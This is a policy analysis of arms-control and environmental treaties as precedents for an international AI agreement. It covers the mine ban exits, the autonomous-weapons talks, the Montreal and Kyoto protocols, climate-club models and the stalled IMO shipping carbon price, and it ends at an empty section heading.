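On 18 March 2025 the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland jointly recommended leaving the Mine Ban Treaty. They argued that the military threat to NATO members bordering Russia and Belarus had grown significantly, and that their forces needed more freedom in how they defend their territory. Two weeks later Finland, which has a border of about 1,340 kilometres with Russia, announced that it also intended to leave. A member can leave on six months' notice. The three Baltic states left in December 2025, Finland in January 2026 and Poland in February 2026.

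All five said, in essence, that they did not want to renounce a weapon that Russia would use if it invaded them. Russia is not a party to the treaty, and its army has laid antipersonnel mines across Ukraine on a very large scale. Minefields slow an attacking army, which matters to small countries that would have to hold out until allies arrived. The five promised to keep to the laws of war, including the rules protecting civilians. Finland and Poland had each destroyed about a million mines after joining in 2012, and would have to buy or build new stocks.

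The treaty does not let a state leave while it is fighting a war, so in July 2025 Ukraine announced that it was suspending the treaty's operation instead. Several members objected that the treaty allows no suspension, since its drafters had meant it to apply above all in wartime.

At the start of 2025, seven members of the treaty bordered Russia, not counting Russia's ally Belarus. Five have left, one has suspended its obligations, and only Norway has stayed. The Norwegian government argued that leaving would weaken the stigma attached to mines. Staying was also easier for Norway than for the others, since its border with Russia is about 200 kilometres long and lies in the far north.

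About 160 states remain in the treaty, so the withdrawals did not set off a general exit. Most of the states that left had joined between 2003 and 2012, when few governments expected a large war in Europe and giving up mines required little sacrifice. After an armed neighbour outside the treaty began using mines in such a war, the ban became harder to accept, and the most exposed members were the first to leave, within months of one another. Members of an AI agreement that renounced a militarily useful system could expect the same pressure if a rival outside the agreement began to use it.

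### Does stigma bind outsiders?

Supporters of the Mine Ban Treaty claim that it changed the behaviour of states that never signed it. They argue that when most of the world bans a weapon, using it becomes disgraceful. In their account, governments that use it damage their reputations, allies become reluctant to cooperate with them, and officers stop planning to use it. The claim matters for AI because, if it is true, a treaty could influence a leading AI power without its consent.

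American behaviour is the best evidence that the mine ban treaty influenced states outside it. Clinton set a date for joining the treaty after his negotiators had rejected it, and Obama and Biden both adopted most of its rules outside Korea. NATO allies that had joined could not help the United States lay mines, which made mines awkward to use in joint operations. China has cut its stockpile from an estimated 110 million mines to fewer than five million, by its own account, and for about two decades has voted for the yearly General Assembly resolution that urges all states to join the treaty. Russia and China also restricted their mine exports.

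The timing weakens the case that the treaty itself changed these countries' behavior. The United States banned exports in 1992, Russia announced export limits in 1994, and China did so in 1996, all before the treaty existed. The treaty can't have caused those steps, though public campaigning against mines may have. China's cuts also followed the milder 1996 rules, which it accepted and which made many of its old mines illegal to use.

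Sceptics reply that countries outside the treaty gave up only what they needed least. American forces fight far from home and move quickly, so minefields often hinder them as much as the enemy. Washington insisted on an exception for Korea, where it expected to defend a fixed line. Russia defended fixed lines in Ukraine from 2022 and used mines freely, despite the stigma. The record since 2022 supports the sceptics more than the campaigners. A strong stigma should have restrained governments when they wanted mines, but it did not restrain Russia, Ukraine or the Baltic states.

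The stigma may still have influenced close decisions. It can dissuade a country from using a weapon that is only moderately useful, and most weapons are only moderately useful to a country at peace. American restraint lasted about 30 years in part because each administration had to justify any change in public. For AI, this suggests that a ban without the frontier powers could discourage uses they consider marginal, such as automating routine decisions, but would have much less effect on capabilities they consider decisive.

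### Talks on autonomous weapons

Autonomous weapons are the closest existing case to an AI treaty, because governments are trying to restrict a military use of AI while the leading developers resist. Once someone activates such a weapon, it can start an attack when its sensors detect something that matches a stored description of a target (Anews, *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?*, 2026). The operator may therefore not know exactly what it will hit, when or where. A drone whose pilot chooses each target by remote control is not an autonomous weapon, and some autonomous weapons use no AI.

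The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the forum that disappointed mine campaigners in 1996, has hosted talks on autonomous weapons since 2014. The laws of war already apply to these weapons, so the dispute is over whether to add specific prohibitions. The Red Cross wants a ban on those that are unpredictable or that target people directly, and restrictions on the rest. The United States and Russia have argued that existing law is enough. China has supported a ban in principle, but in a 2022 paper it defined the unacceptable weapons so narrowly that few real ones would qualify. The definition covers only weapons that are lethal, act without any human control throughout their task, cannot be switched off, kill indiscriminately and can expand their own abilities by learning. No army would want a weapon it could not switch off, so such a ban would barely restrict China.

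### The votes in the General Assembly

Governments that wanted faster progress turned to the UN General Assembly, where no state has a veto. Its resolutions on such matters are not binding, but the votes show how many governments support a rule. Austria led the first resolution on autonomous weapons in 2023. In the Assembly's disarmament committee, 164 states voted in favour, including the United States, five voted against, including Russia, and eight abstained, including China.

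In November 2024 the committee approved a second resolution by 161 votes to three, with 13 abstentions. It set up talks in New York open to all states, including those outside the weapons convention, according to *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* by Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition of campaign groups. When the full Assembly voted in December, Russia, Belarus and North Korea opposed the text and China abstained again. Human Rights Watch's *Killer robots UN vote should spur treaty negotiations* (2024) lists Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland and Ukraine among the other states that abstained. All five stopped observing the mine ban within about a year. Countries that feared a Russian attack were already unwilling to endorse new limits on weapons that Russia was free to build.

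The United States changed sides in 2025, voting with Russia against the resolution on autonomous weapons and against a companion text on military uses of AI, which it had supported a year earlier. The American delegation complained that the companion text could lead towards a global system for governing AI, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. The change had little effect on the vote count. The committee approved the autonomous weapons text by 156 votes to five, with eight abstentions, according to Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. The full Assembly adopted it on 1 December by 164 to six, with seven abstentions, according to the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025).

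In October 2026, 163 states voted in the committee for a resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument. American opposition had led few other governments to change their votes. But voting for talks commits a government to little, and it may still refuse to ratify the resulting agreement.

### The summit in A Coruña

In 2023 the Netherlands and South Korea started a separate series of summits on military AI, which produced voluntary declarations in the hope that the largest military powers would find these easier to accept than treaties. About 60 states, including the United States and China, endorsed a call to action at the first summit, in The Hague. In Seoul in 2024, the United States endorsed a more detailed document, but China did not.

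Neither the United States nor China signed the declaration at the third summit, held in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026. Of the 85 countries that attended, 35 signed, among them Britain, France, Germany, Canada, South Korea and Ukraine. The declaration set out 20 principles, including human responsibility for AI-powered weapons, clear chains of command, testing and risk assessment, and sharing information about national oversight where security allows. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, described the difficulty as a prisoner's dilemma, in which governments want responsible limits but fear restricting themselves while Russia and China move quickly.

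Making the document voluntary did not bring in either power. The United States had sponsored its own voluntary declaration on military AI in 2023, so its absence in 2026 was due more to a change of government than to the text. Ukraine's signature is more informative, because Ukraine had stopped observing a binding ban on mines but accepted principles that left it free to use whatever weapons it needed.

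### The November 2026 Review Conference

In early September 2026 a group of government experts under the weapons convention tried to agree on a text in time for a review conference in November. On the day the talks were due to end, Le Poidevin (2026) reported in *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* that American and Russian opposition had made diplomats doubt the talks would succeed. The next day the Dutch foreign minister announced that the convention's 128 members had agreed on a text defining lethal autonomous weapons, according to The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). The experts had settled on elements of a possible agreement, but not on whether it would be binding.

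The review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating a set of rules, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). The Jerusalem Post's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* reports that around 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. Russia held up the first day by objecting to the agenda. The United States then proposed up to five years of discussion on optional guidelines, according to KPBS's *Killer robots* (2026). At 4:30 a.m. on 21 November, the delegates announced a compromise.

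Under that compromise, the experts have two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) quotes the UN disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, calling the compromise a "significant achievement", although Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a binding agreement by the end of 2026. The Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate one. The supporters gained a 2028 deadline instead of the five years the United States wanted, and the new mandate keeps a binding protocol possible. But the United States and Russia will still have a veto in 2028, and they made no concessions in Geneva that would prevent them from using it.

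### Whether to proceed without the objectors

If the convention had used the Oslo rule, 86 of its 128 members could have adopted a binding mandate, and roughly 100 wanted one. Campaigners have therefore long urged willing governments to leave the forum, as Canada did in 1996, and either call their own conference or take the matter to the General Assembly. In March 2013, for example, Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on the Arms Trade Treaty, which regulates international sales of conventional weapons. Five days later the Assembly adopted the same text by 154 votes to three. China abstained, but joined the treaty in 2020.

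One argument for leaving is that the talks are slow. The Los Angeles Times quotes Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, as saying that "technology is moving faster than diplomacy". Another two years of talks may produce voluntary guidelines or nothing, while armies buy the weapons and build their plans around them. A majority could also write clear prohibitions instead of the weak wording that all 128 members would accept. And a treaty with many members would attach a stigma to the weapons that later governments in Washington, Moscow or Beijing would have to take into account.

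Those who prefer to stay in the consensus forum argue that rules on a weapon are worth little unless its users accept them. The General Assembly's 2017 ban on nuclear weapons has more than 70 parties, but no nuclear-armed state has joined, and none has given up a warhead because of it. In 1995 the consensus forum's members banned lasers designed to blind people permanently, before any army had used them widely, and the United States, Russia and China all later accepted the rule. That ban was easy to agree on because few generals wanted such lasers, but many want autonomous weapons, partly because a drone that finds its own target can keep going when jamming cuts the radio link that a remotely piloted drone depends on.

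Autonomous weapons would also be harder to stigmatize than mines were. Anyone who digs up an antipersonnel mine can identify it and often trace its maker, and when a mine maims a child years after a war, people need no further proof to condemn the weapon. An autonomous drone strike leaves much the same wreckage as one that a pilot directed. Establishing whether a human approved the target may require software and military records that the attacking state keeps secret, and that state can simply claim that someone did. The trade would be harder to end, too. Anna Hehir of the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risks, told KPBS that individuals and criminal groups can already buy or build such weapons easily.

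A treaty among willing states could still be useful if its drafters chose rules that members can verify and can safely follow whatever Russia does. Members could require their own forces to log who approved each strike, refuse to export weapons that hunt people, and ban those weapons from policing, where restraint gives no foreign army an advantage. A total ban on autonomous weapons would require Poland or Ukraine to give up a weapon Russia could still use, a risk they have just refused to take with mines. The twenty governments that issued a joint call on frontier AI in September 2026 will face a similar choice between a broad agreement and a durable one if the United States or China stays out.

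## Ozone and climate: trade penalties and entry thresholds

The mine ban imposed no direct penalty on countries that stayed outside it. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer, restricted members' trade with outsiders and later paid poorer countries to comply, and every country eventually joined. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997, on greenhouse gases, had no penalty for staying out or for leaving. The United States never joined, and Canada left. Economists have used the two cases to work out when the threat of lost trade can bring in a reluctant state, and how many members a treaty needs before the threat works.

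### The Montreal Protocol

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were the standard coolant in refrigerators and air conditioners, and manufacturers also used them in spray cans and foam. CFCs drift into the upper atmosphere and destroy ozone, which shields life from ultraviolet light. Under the original protocol, industrial countries had to freeze CFC consumption at the 1986 level from mid-1989 and halve it by 1999. The parties later tightened the schedule, and industrial countries gave up nearly all CFCs by 1996.

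According to *Article 16* in the UN Environment Programme's edition of the text, the treaty would take effect on 1 January 1989 if at least eleven countries, together accounting for two-thirds of the world's 1986 consumption, had ratified it. It met both conditions on time. Eleven is a small number, but members could hardly have reached two-thirds of consumption without the United States and the European Community, the two largest consumers. Either could therefore have delayed the treaty, and the rule caused no delay only because both ratified in 1988.

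The United States wanted the treaty. It had banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, and in 1986 DuPont, the largest producer, backed international limits. The Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the protocol's cuts would cost the country about $21 billion up to 2075. It put the benefits, mainly fewer deaths from skin cancer, at about $1.4 trillion even if no other country acted. The Senate approved the treaty 83 to 0. Barrett (1998), in *A Theory of International Cooperation*, argues that the benefits were so large compared with the cost that every industrial country would have wanted to ban the chemicals on its own. The remaining difficulties were making a ban attractive to poorer countries and stopping producers from moving to countries outside the treaty.

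The Montreal Protocol used trade rules to deal with producers. Members had to stop importing the listed chemicals from non-parties within a year of the treaty taking effect, according to UNEP's *Article 4*. From 1993, developing-country members could no longer export the chemicals to non-parties, and industrial members had to count such exports as their own consumption. Members also agreed to list products containing the chemicals and ban imports of those products from non-parties. They promised to discourage exports of CFC-making technology to non-parties and to give no new subsidies, loans or guarantees for exporting the plants there. A non-party could avoid the import bans if it reported its data and members found that it was meeting the treaty's limits.

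Poorer countries that used few CFCs got ten extra years to comply. China and India, which had growing demand for refrigerators, still refused to join without funding. In 1990 the members agreed that industrial countries would pay into a fund to cover poorer members' extra costs. The fund began with $160 million for three years, and donors promised up to $80 million more if large countries such as China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. South Korea, which exported refrigerators and air-conditioned cars, also joined in 1992, as the ban on products approached. By 2009 every member of the United Nations was a party.

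It is hard to say how much of this the trade rules achieved, because the money arrived at about the same time and chemical companies were developing affordable substitutes. Barrett credits the threat of trade sanctions with deterring free riders, but he argues that industrial countries needed no deterrent because the ban was in their own interest. The Montreal record is therefore good evidence that the threat of losing trade can persuade countries like South Korea to join once the largest markets have, but it doesn't show that the same threat would have persuaded the United States.

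### The Kyoto Protocol

Under Kyoto, industrial countries promised to cut their greenhouse gas emissions to about 5% below the 1990 level, on average, between 2008 and 2012. Developing countries, including China, had no targets. To take effect, the treaty needed ratification by 55 countries, including industrial countries that had produced at least 55% of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. The United States alone had produced 36.1%.

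In July 1997, before negotiators had finished the Kyoto Protocol, the US Senate voted 95 to 0 against any climate treaty that set limits for industrial countries but not for developing ones, or that would seriously harm the American economy. The Clinton administration signed the protocol in 1998 but never sent it to the Senate, and President George W. Bush rejected it in March 2001.

After the United States refused, the remaining countries accounted for 63.9% of the emissions, so the treaty could still narrowly reach the 55% threshold. Russia, with 17.4%, could now block it alone. If Japan, with 8.5%, had refused, the total would have fallen to 55.4%, and almost any other refusal would then have blocked the treaty. Both countries used this leverage. In 2001 the European Union accepted a demand from Japan, Russia and Canada for generous credits for the carbon that forests absorb. Russia then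 waited to ratify until the European Union had agreed terms for Russia's entry to the World Trade Organization. It ratified in November 2004, and the protocol took effect in February 2005, more than seven years after its adoption. When a large state refuses to join a treaty with a weighted threshold, the next largest can demand more in return for ratifying.

Canada ratified the Kyoto Protocol in 2002 with a target of 6% below its 1990 emissions, but its emissions rose well above the 1990 level. In December 2011 it announced its withdrawal, and its environment minister said that complying would have cost about 14 billion Canadian dollars in foreign credits. The withdrawal took effect a year later, just before the first round of targets ended. "There were no penalties for dropping out," the Yale economist William Nordhaus said in a 2014 lecture, according to *William Nordhaus a new model for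 climate treaties* (2014), from the research institute IIASA.

Studies disagree about what Kyoto did to emissions. All 36 countries that stayed for the whole first round complied, nine of them by buying credits. Much of the reduction came from the collapse of heavy industry in Russia and eastern Europe in the early 1990s, before the treaty existed. In 2012 the economists Rahel Aichele and Gabriel Felbermayr compared countries with and without binding targets, and estimated that the targets cut domestic emissions by about 7%. They found no change in carbon footprints, which include emissions from making imported goods, so members had in effect moved part of their pollution abroad. Other economists have found little effect even on domestic emissions. Nordhaus writes in *Climate Clubs to Overcome Free-Riding*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, that the cuts would have had a limited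 effect on the climate even if extended indefinitely. A second round of targets needed 144 ratifications and took effect on its last day, 31 December 2020.

### Paris and the American exits

The 2015 Paris Agreement lets each country set its own target, with no penalty for missing it. It took effect less than eleven months after it was adopted. *How to Fix Failing Global Climate Accords* (Foreign Affairs, 2020) groups it with Kyoto as a voluntary arrangement that encourages free riding.

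The United States has left the Paris Agreement twice. The first exit took effect on 4 November 2020, and President Biden's government rejoined on 19 February 2021, according to 21st Century Chronicle. President Trump gave notice again a week after returning to office, and the second exit took effect on 27 January 2026, according to the United Nations' *United States of America* (2025). On 27 February 2026 the United States also gave notice that it would leave the 1992 climate convention, the parent treaty of both Kyoto and Paris. That exit takes effect a year after the notice, according to the United Nations' *United States of America* (2026). Only parties to the convention can belong to the Paris Agreement, so a future president would have to rejoin the convention before rejoining the agreement. Lawyers disagree about whether rejoining the convention would need a new Senate vote.

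By early 2026, no other country had followed the United States out of the Paris Agreement, according to Resources' *America's Great Global Governance Withdrawal Risks Global Climate Action*. Staying required little of them, since the agreement lets each government decide how much to do. The members have found it harder to agree to do more. Their November 2026 summit in Antalya, Turkey, ran almost 50 hours over and ended without an overall agreement, Mail & Guardian's *COP31 collapses without climate deal as fossil fuel and finance divisions deepen* (2026) reports. It was the first such failure since 2009, according to Hindustan Times' *COP31 failure represents a serious setback for global climate action*. The United States sent no delegation, but its absence was at most one cause. The European Union, Britain and several of the countries most exposed to warming rejected a text that did not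 mention fossil fuels, and many governments were preoccupied with a war in Iran and high oil prices.

Some members have tried smaller groups. In May 2026 the European Union, China and Brazil launched a coalition to align how countries measure and verify emissions in their carbon markets, according to The Brussels Times' *EU, Brazil, China unite for stricter carbon controls, offsets, and emissions cuts*. Germany and New Zealand were the first to join. The coalition plans no tariffs against outsiders. Sandy and Horta (2026), in *Mercados de carbono fragmentados desafiam liderança do Brasil*, report that earlier attempts at climate clubs failed, partly because developing countries feared that rich ones would use them to impose a global carbon price and punish poorer countries' industries.

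Since January 2026 the European Union has unilaterally charged importers of steel, cement and several other goods for the carbon emitted in making them, and Britain plans a similar charge from January 2027. Britain will give credit for carbon prices paid under India's new trading scheme, rewarding India for pricing carbon. But in September 2026 the BRICS countries, a group that includes Brazil, China and India, condemned such charges as punitive and protectionist, according to Down To Earth's *BRICS backs carbon market cooperation while opposing unilateral CBAM* (2026).

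### Why voluntary coalitions stay small

Barrett's 1998 paper explains why a treaty without penalties tends to attract few members. In its model, N identical states each decide whether to cut pollution. If z states cut, a state that does not cut gets bz, and one that does gets dz − c, where c is the cost of cutting.

Suppose there are 100 states, and each cut costs the state that makes it 3.5 and gives every state, including that one, a benefit of 1 (so b = d = 1). A state that cuts alone loses 2.5. If all 100 cut, each gains 100 − 3.5 = 96.5. Every state would prefer that to no cuts at all, but none has a reason to cut on its own.

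A treaty changes this a little, because its members decide together. Three members would each get 3 − 3.5 = −0.5 from cutting, so they would not cut. Four would each get 0.5, so they cut. None of the four will leave, because the other three would then stop cutting and the leaver would lose its 0.5. A fifth state will not join, because it gets a benefit of 4 outside without cutting and would get only 5 − 3.5 = 1.5 as a member. The stable coalition therefore has four members, the smallest whole number above c/d, and achieves 4% of the possible gain.

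The members could try to hold a larger group together by agreeing that everyone will stop cutting emissions if anyone leaves. With all 100 states inside, that threat would keep each one in if states believed it. They would not, because after one departure the remaining 99 would each lose 95.5 by carrying it out. It therefore fails Barrett's requirement that a threat still be worth carrying out when the time comes.

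A treaty can keep all 100 states only when they gain little from cooperating. If cutting costs each state 99.5 instead of 3.5, a single departure would make it pointless for the rest to continue, so nobody leaves. But each state then gains only 0.5 from the treaty, for a total of 50, compared with 9,650 in the first example.

Barrett's model assumes that states are identical, though he acknowledges that real ones are not. Later models relax other assumptions. *Self-Enforcing Environmental Agreements and International Trade* adds trade in fuel and goods and finds that stable coalitions can be much larger, although larger coalitions do not necessarily make deeper emissions cuts.

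### Adding a penalty

Barrett mentions trade sanctions as a way round the problem but does not work them into this model. A simple extension shows how they could help. Suppose each member imposes a penalty of 0.05 on each outsider, at no cost to itself. An outsider facing k members then loses 0.05k. Joining still costs it a net 2.5 (it pays 3.5 and gains 1 from its own cut). The two are equal when

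0.05k = 2.5, or k = 50.

With 30 members, the penalty is 1.5, so outsiders stay out, members do better by leaving, and the coalition shrinks back to four. With 60 members, the penalty is 3, so outsiders join. Each new member raises the penalty on the remaining outsiders until all 100 states are inside. A state that then left would save 2.5 but lose 4.95 to the penalty.

The same treaty can therefore end with four members or with a hundred, depending on how many it has when it starts. An entry threshold solves this problem. If the treaty binds nobody until 51 states have ratified, a state can ratify early without paying for cuts while few others are in, and the penalty is strong enough from the first day. Similarly, the Montreal Protocol's trade bans began only after countries with two-thirds of consumption had joined. Basing that threshold on consumption instead of the number of countries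 makes sense because a trade ban's strength depends on how much of the market the member countries account for.

Trade penalties can fail to bring in a large state that trades little with the members. Suppose one state pollutes ten times as much as each of the other 99. Cutting its pollution costs it 35 and gives every state, including itself, a benefit of 10, so it loses 25 by joining. If it traded with members in proportion to its size, each member could impose a penalty of 0.5 on it, and it would join once 50 were inside, like the other states. If it trades only a fifth as much, the penalty falls to 0.1 per member, and bringing it in would take 250 members when there are only 99 other states.

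The other 99 could still do well without it, each getting 95.5 instead of 105.5. But the large state could impose penalties of its own. A coalition member loses only 2.4 by leaving, so a penalty of 3 on each member would make leaving worthwhile.

### Nordhaus's climate club

Nordhaus (2015), in *Climate Clubs*, tests a similar idea with data on real economies. The right carbon price for the world equals the worldwide damage from one more tonne of carbon dioxide. Without cooperation, a country that considers only its own interest charges that price multiplied by its share of the world economy, so ten equal countries would each charge a tenth of the right price. Using countries' actual sizes, he calculates that the average price would be about 12% of the right one.

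Members of his proposed club agree on a minimum carbon price, such as $25 a tonne, which each can reach through a tax or a trading scheme. They then charge one flat tariff on all imports from non-members. He rejects the more common proposal of taxing only the carbon in imported goods, because it would cover too few emissions. American coal power stations, for example, are a major source of emissions, but the United States exports less than 1% of its electricity.

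His model divides the world into 15 regions and assumes that each maximises its own national income. It tests 44 versions of the club, combining four carbon prices, from $12.50 to $100 a tonne, with eleven tariffs, from 0 to 10%. For each version, a computer starts with some set of members and repeatedly picks a random group of regions to join or leave. It keeps the change if every region in the group gains, and stops when it can find no group that would gain by changing.

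Without a tariff, no region joins in any version of the model. When Nordhaus started it with Kyoto's original industrial members and no penalties, that coalition collapsed every time. At a carbon price of $12.50 or $25 a tonne, a tariff of about 2% or more brings in every region. At $50, a 5% tariff achieves more than 90% of the possible gain. At $100, even a 10% tariff does not bring in every region, and with lower tariffs most regions stay out and pay the penalty.

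Nordhaus gives the United States as an example, assuming that all other high-income countries have joined, the carbon price is $25, and the tariff is either zero or 4%. The figures are in billions of 2011 dollars a year.

| Tariff on outsiders | US joins | US stays out | Gain from joining |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −1.2 | 7.0 | −8.2 |
| 4% | 35.5 | −8.6 | 44.1 |

Most of the gain comes from the tariffs that the United States would collect from the remaining outsiders. In the model, a small tariff benefits the country that imposes it, because foreign sellers absorb part of it by lowering their prices. Members therefore have no reason to abandon the punishment, unlike the 99 states in Barrett's example. In the 40 versions of the model with a tariff, the United States joined in 70%, China in 63% and the European Union in 83%.

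These results depend heavily on a rule against retaliation by outsiders. Nordhaus proposes amending international trade law to permit the tariffs and forbid retaliation, but a country that dislikes the club would have little reason to accept the amendment. He also excludes payments between members, because any division of the gains could lead a majority to demand a better one. The Montreal Protocol's fund did not cause such disputes, perhaps because it covered only poorer countries' extra costs. Nordhaus presents the results as an extended example rather than a specific proposal, and warns that such a club could damage the trading system.

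### What fails for AI

The $100 carbon price is the closest case to an AI halt. As the target price rises, joining costs a country more, but the tariff costs an outsider the same, so countries stay out. A government that expects advanced AI to bring lasting economic or military dominance would expect to lose far more by joining a halt than by accepting any carbon price. In Nordhaus's example, staying out of the club costs the United States $15.6 billion a year in lost trade. Doubling that sum to match the growth of the American economy since 2011 gives only about a tenth of the almost $286 billion that private investors put into American AI in 2025. A tariff large enough to outweigh a decisive lead would be many times higher than 10%, and it would hurt members too.

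That calculation changes if a frontier power comes to believe that superintelligence would endanger its own population. Like the United States in 1987, it would then have reasons to act whatever other countries did. Evidence that convinces Washington or Beijing of the danger would probably do more to bring about a halt than any tariff.

The assumption that the outsider will not retaliate is also weaker for AI than for carbon, because the outsider may supply the members' chips. The United States has already threatened governments over a carbon price on shipping. Members might still hold firm if they traded more with one another than with the outsider, but few countries could replace American chips quickly.

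Both models also assume that the members' efforts keep their value when a state stays out. That is reasonable for carbon, where the 99 states still got most of the benefit, but not for a halt meant to prevent a single irreversible disaster. Nordhaus notes that his model leaves out catastrophic thresholds, and that a treaty built around one could become unstable when several countries enter and leave.

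Trade penalties also work slowly. The Montreal Protocol gave its members a year to stop importing the chemicals from non-members, and several more years before they had to ban products containing them. A frontier power could train new generations of models before comparable penalties began to hurt. A tariff on AI products alone would miss models used only in-house, much as a tax on the carbon in traded goods misses most emissions from coal power. A flat tariff on all imports would close that gap but cost everyone more.

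The Montreal Protocol's methods look more useful against small outsiders than against the United States or China. Besides withholding chips, members of an AI treaty could refuse to finance data centres in countries that stay out, much as the protocol's members agreed not to subsidise new CFC plants in non-member countries.

Drafters could also copy Montreal's exemption for non-parties that comply. If the United States or China refused to sign, it might still let its companies open their models to testing so they could keep selling to members. But Montreal's members could check a country's claims against records of chemical production and trade. An AI agreement would need comparable evidence of what companies train and run at home.

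## The shipping carbon price and the global minimum tax: agreements the United States opposed

Nordhaus assumed that outsiders would not retaliate against his climate club. In 2025 the United States threatened retaliation over two agreements that would have charged American companies without its consent. The first, a carbon price for ships, was months from adoption and has still not been adopted. The second, a minimum tax on multinational companies, was already law in dozens of countries, which then exempted American ones from most of it.

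### How the shipping price would work

Ships produce about 3% of global emissions, and national pledges under the Paris Agreement do not cover international shipping (Gabbatiss, 2025). In 2023 the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, set a goal of net-zero emissions by about 2050. Its Net-Zero Framework would add measures to meet this goal to Annex VI of MARPOL, the main treaty on pollution from ships. That annex has 108 parties with 97% of the world's merchant tonnage, and the new rules would apply to ships above 5,000 gross tonnage (IMO, 2025).

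Each ship would report the greenhouse gas intensity of its fuel, meaning the emissions per unit of energy, counted from the fuel's production to its burning. The framework would compare that figure with two targets. The easier target is 4% below a benchmark in 2028 and 30% below it in 2035, and the harder target is 17% below it in 2028 and 43% below it in 2035. A ship would pay $380 for each tonne of emissions above the easier target, and $100 for each tonne between the two targets. It could avoid the $380 charge by buying surplus units from ships that beat the harder target.

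A ship that burns fuel at the benchmark and emits 10,000 tonnes in 2028 would miss the easier target by 4%, or 400 tonnes, which would cost $152,000. The gap between the targets is another 13%, or 1,300 tonnes, which would cost $130,000. The total of $282,000 is about $28 for each tonne emitted, far below the headline price. If the prices stayed the same, the ship would pay about $127 a tonne in 2035.

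Researchers at University College London expected the charges to raise $11–12 billion a year at first. A fund would use the money to reward cleaner ships and help poorer countries.

### The approval of April 2025

Pacific island states had led a group of more than 60 countries that wanted a levy on every tonne of emissions. China, Brazil, Saudi Arabia and South Africa preferred a system in which ships trade credits, and Singapore proposed the two-target compromise. The United States left the talks midway, called carbon pricing "blatantly unfair" and urged others to leave too. According to Gabbatiss, its absence did not overtly disrupt the talks, since it is not one of the biggest players in international shipping. On 11 April Saudi Arabia called a vote, and the framework passed 63 to 16, with the European Union's members, China, India and Brazil in favour. About two dozen states abstained,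 including Pacific islands that thought the deal too weak.

Formal adoption, planned for October, needed a two-thirds majority of the parties voting. An adopted amendment then takes effect unless enough parties object within a set period of at least ten months. The law firm Hill Dickinson explains in *IMO's Net-Zero Framework* that objections block an amendment if they come from a third of the parties or from parties with half the world's tonnage. A party that objects is not bound by an amendment that takes effect, but MARPOL requires port states to treat that party's ships no more favorably than anyone else's. An American ship calling at Rotterdam would therefore have faced the new rules even if Washington had rejected them.

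### The American case and the American threats

On 12 August 2025, four members of President Trump's cabinet set out the US government's objections in the *Joint Statement on Protecting American Consumers and Shipping Industries* (Rubio, Lutnick and colleagues, 2025). They described the framework as a carbon tax on Americans by an unaccountable UN body. They argued that it would require expensive fuels that are not available at global scale, benefit China, and exclude liquefied natural gas and biofuels, where American industry leads. They also said that even small vessels would owe millions of dollars.

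The complaint about cost has some basis. An assessment that the IMO commissioned from the UN's trade body found that every option would raise shipping costs and somewhat harm the world economy, though it did not count the benefits of slowing climate change. The claim about American fuels is weaker. Campaigners had criticised the framework because gas and low-quality biofuels could still be profitable under it, and the American Renewable Fuels Association called the framework an "enormous potential market opportunity". The remark about small vessels does not account for the 5,000-tonne limit. The objection to a UN body collecting money has more support abroad. By November 2026 several delegations were arguing that mandatory payments fall outside Annex VI, according to Ship & Bunker's *No Net-Zero Framework Vote This Week as IMO Extends MEPC 85* (2026).

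On 10 October 2025, a week before the planned adoption, three US cabinet secretaries listed measures they were considering if the framework passed, including higher port fees, sanctions, investigations of anticompetitive practices and a ban on ships entering American ports. The government also threatened tariffs, visa restrictions on crews and sanctions on individual officials who backed the plan, according to The Maritime Executive's *Trump Takes Aim at IMO and the Net Zero Framework*. In E&E News's *US accused of threatening EU diplomats in bid to kill shipping rules*, eight European envoys, officials and observers said anonymously that delegates had reported threats of personal consequences, such as relatives losing visas.

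### The vote to adjourn

On 17 October Saudi Arabia moved to adjourn the session for a year. The motion passed by 57 votes to 49, with 21 abstentions, according to S&P Global's *IMO member states delay green bunker talks by a year* (2025). It needed a simple majority, 54 of the 106 votes cast, so it would have failed if four of its supporters had voted against it. But defeating the motion would not have secured adoption, which required a two-thirds majority. The 49 votes against adjourning were far short of that.

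China, India and Panama voted for the framework in April but for delay in October. Japan, Greece and Cyprus, all large shipowning countries, also supported it in April but abstained in October. Greece and Cyprus broke with an agreed European Union position, as Politis reports in *EU Rift at IMO as Cyprus and Greece Abstain*. Several Pacific islands moved the other way and backed the framework as better than nothing. Turnout also mattered, since 127 states took part in October, up from about 104 in April.

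Even researchers who wanted the framework to pass disagree about how much of this was due to American pressure. In India Shipping News' *Adoption of the IMO NZF delayed* (2025), the UCL group took the changed votes as evidence that the threats had worked. Its later analysis, in India Shipping News' *Post-mortem on IMO's Net Zero Framework discussions*, called American and Saudi pressure central but said the causes were hard to separate. Panama was clearly vulnerable because it relies on its canal and its registry of foreign ships, which both need access to American ports. China was in a trade dispute with Washington, which may have made a concession on shipping attractive, but it had also resisted the flat levy from the start. Voting to adjourn also let governments under pressure satisfy Washington without formally rejecting the framework.

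### The framework's return in 2026

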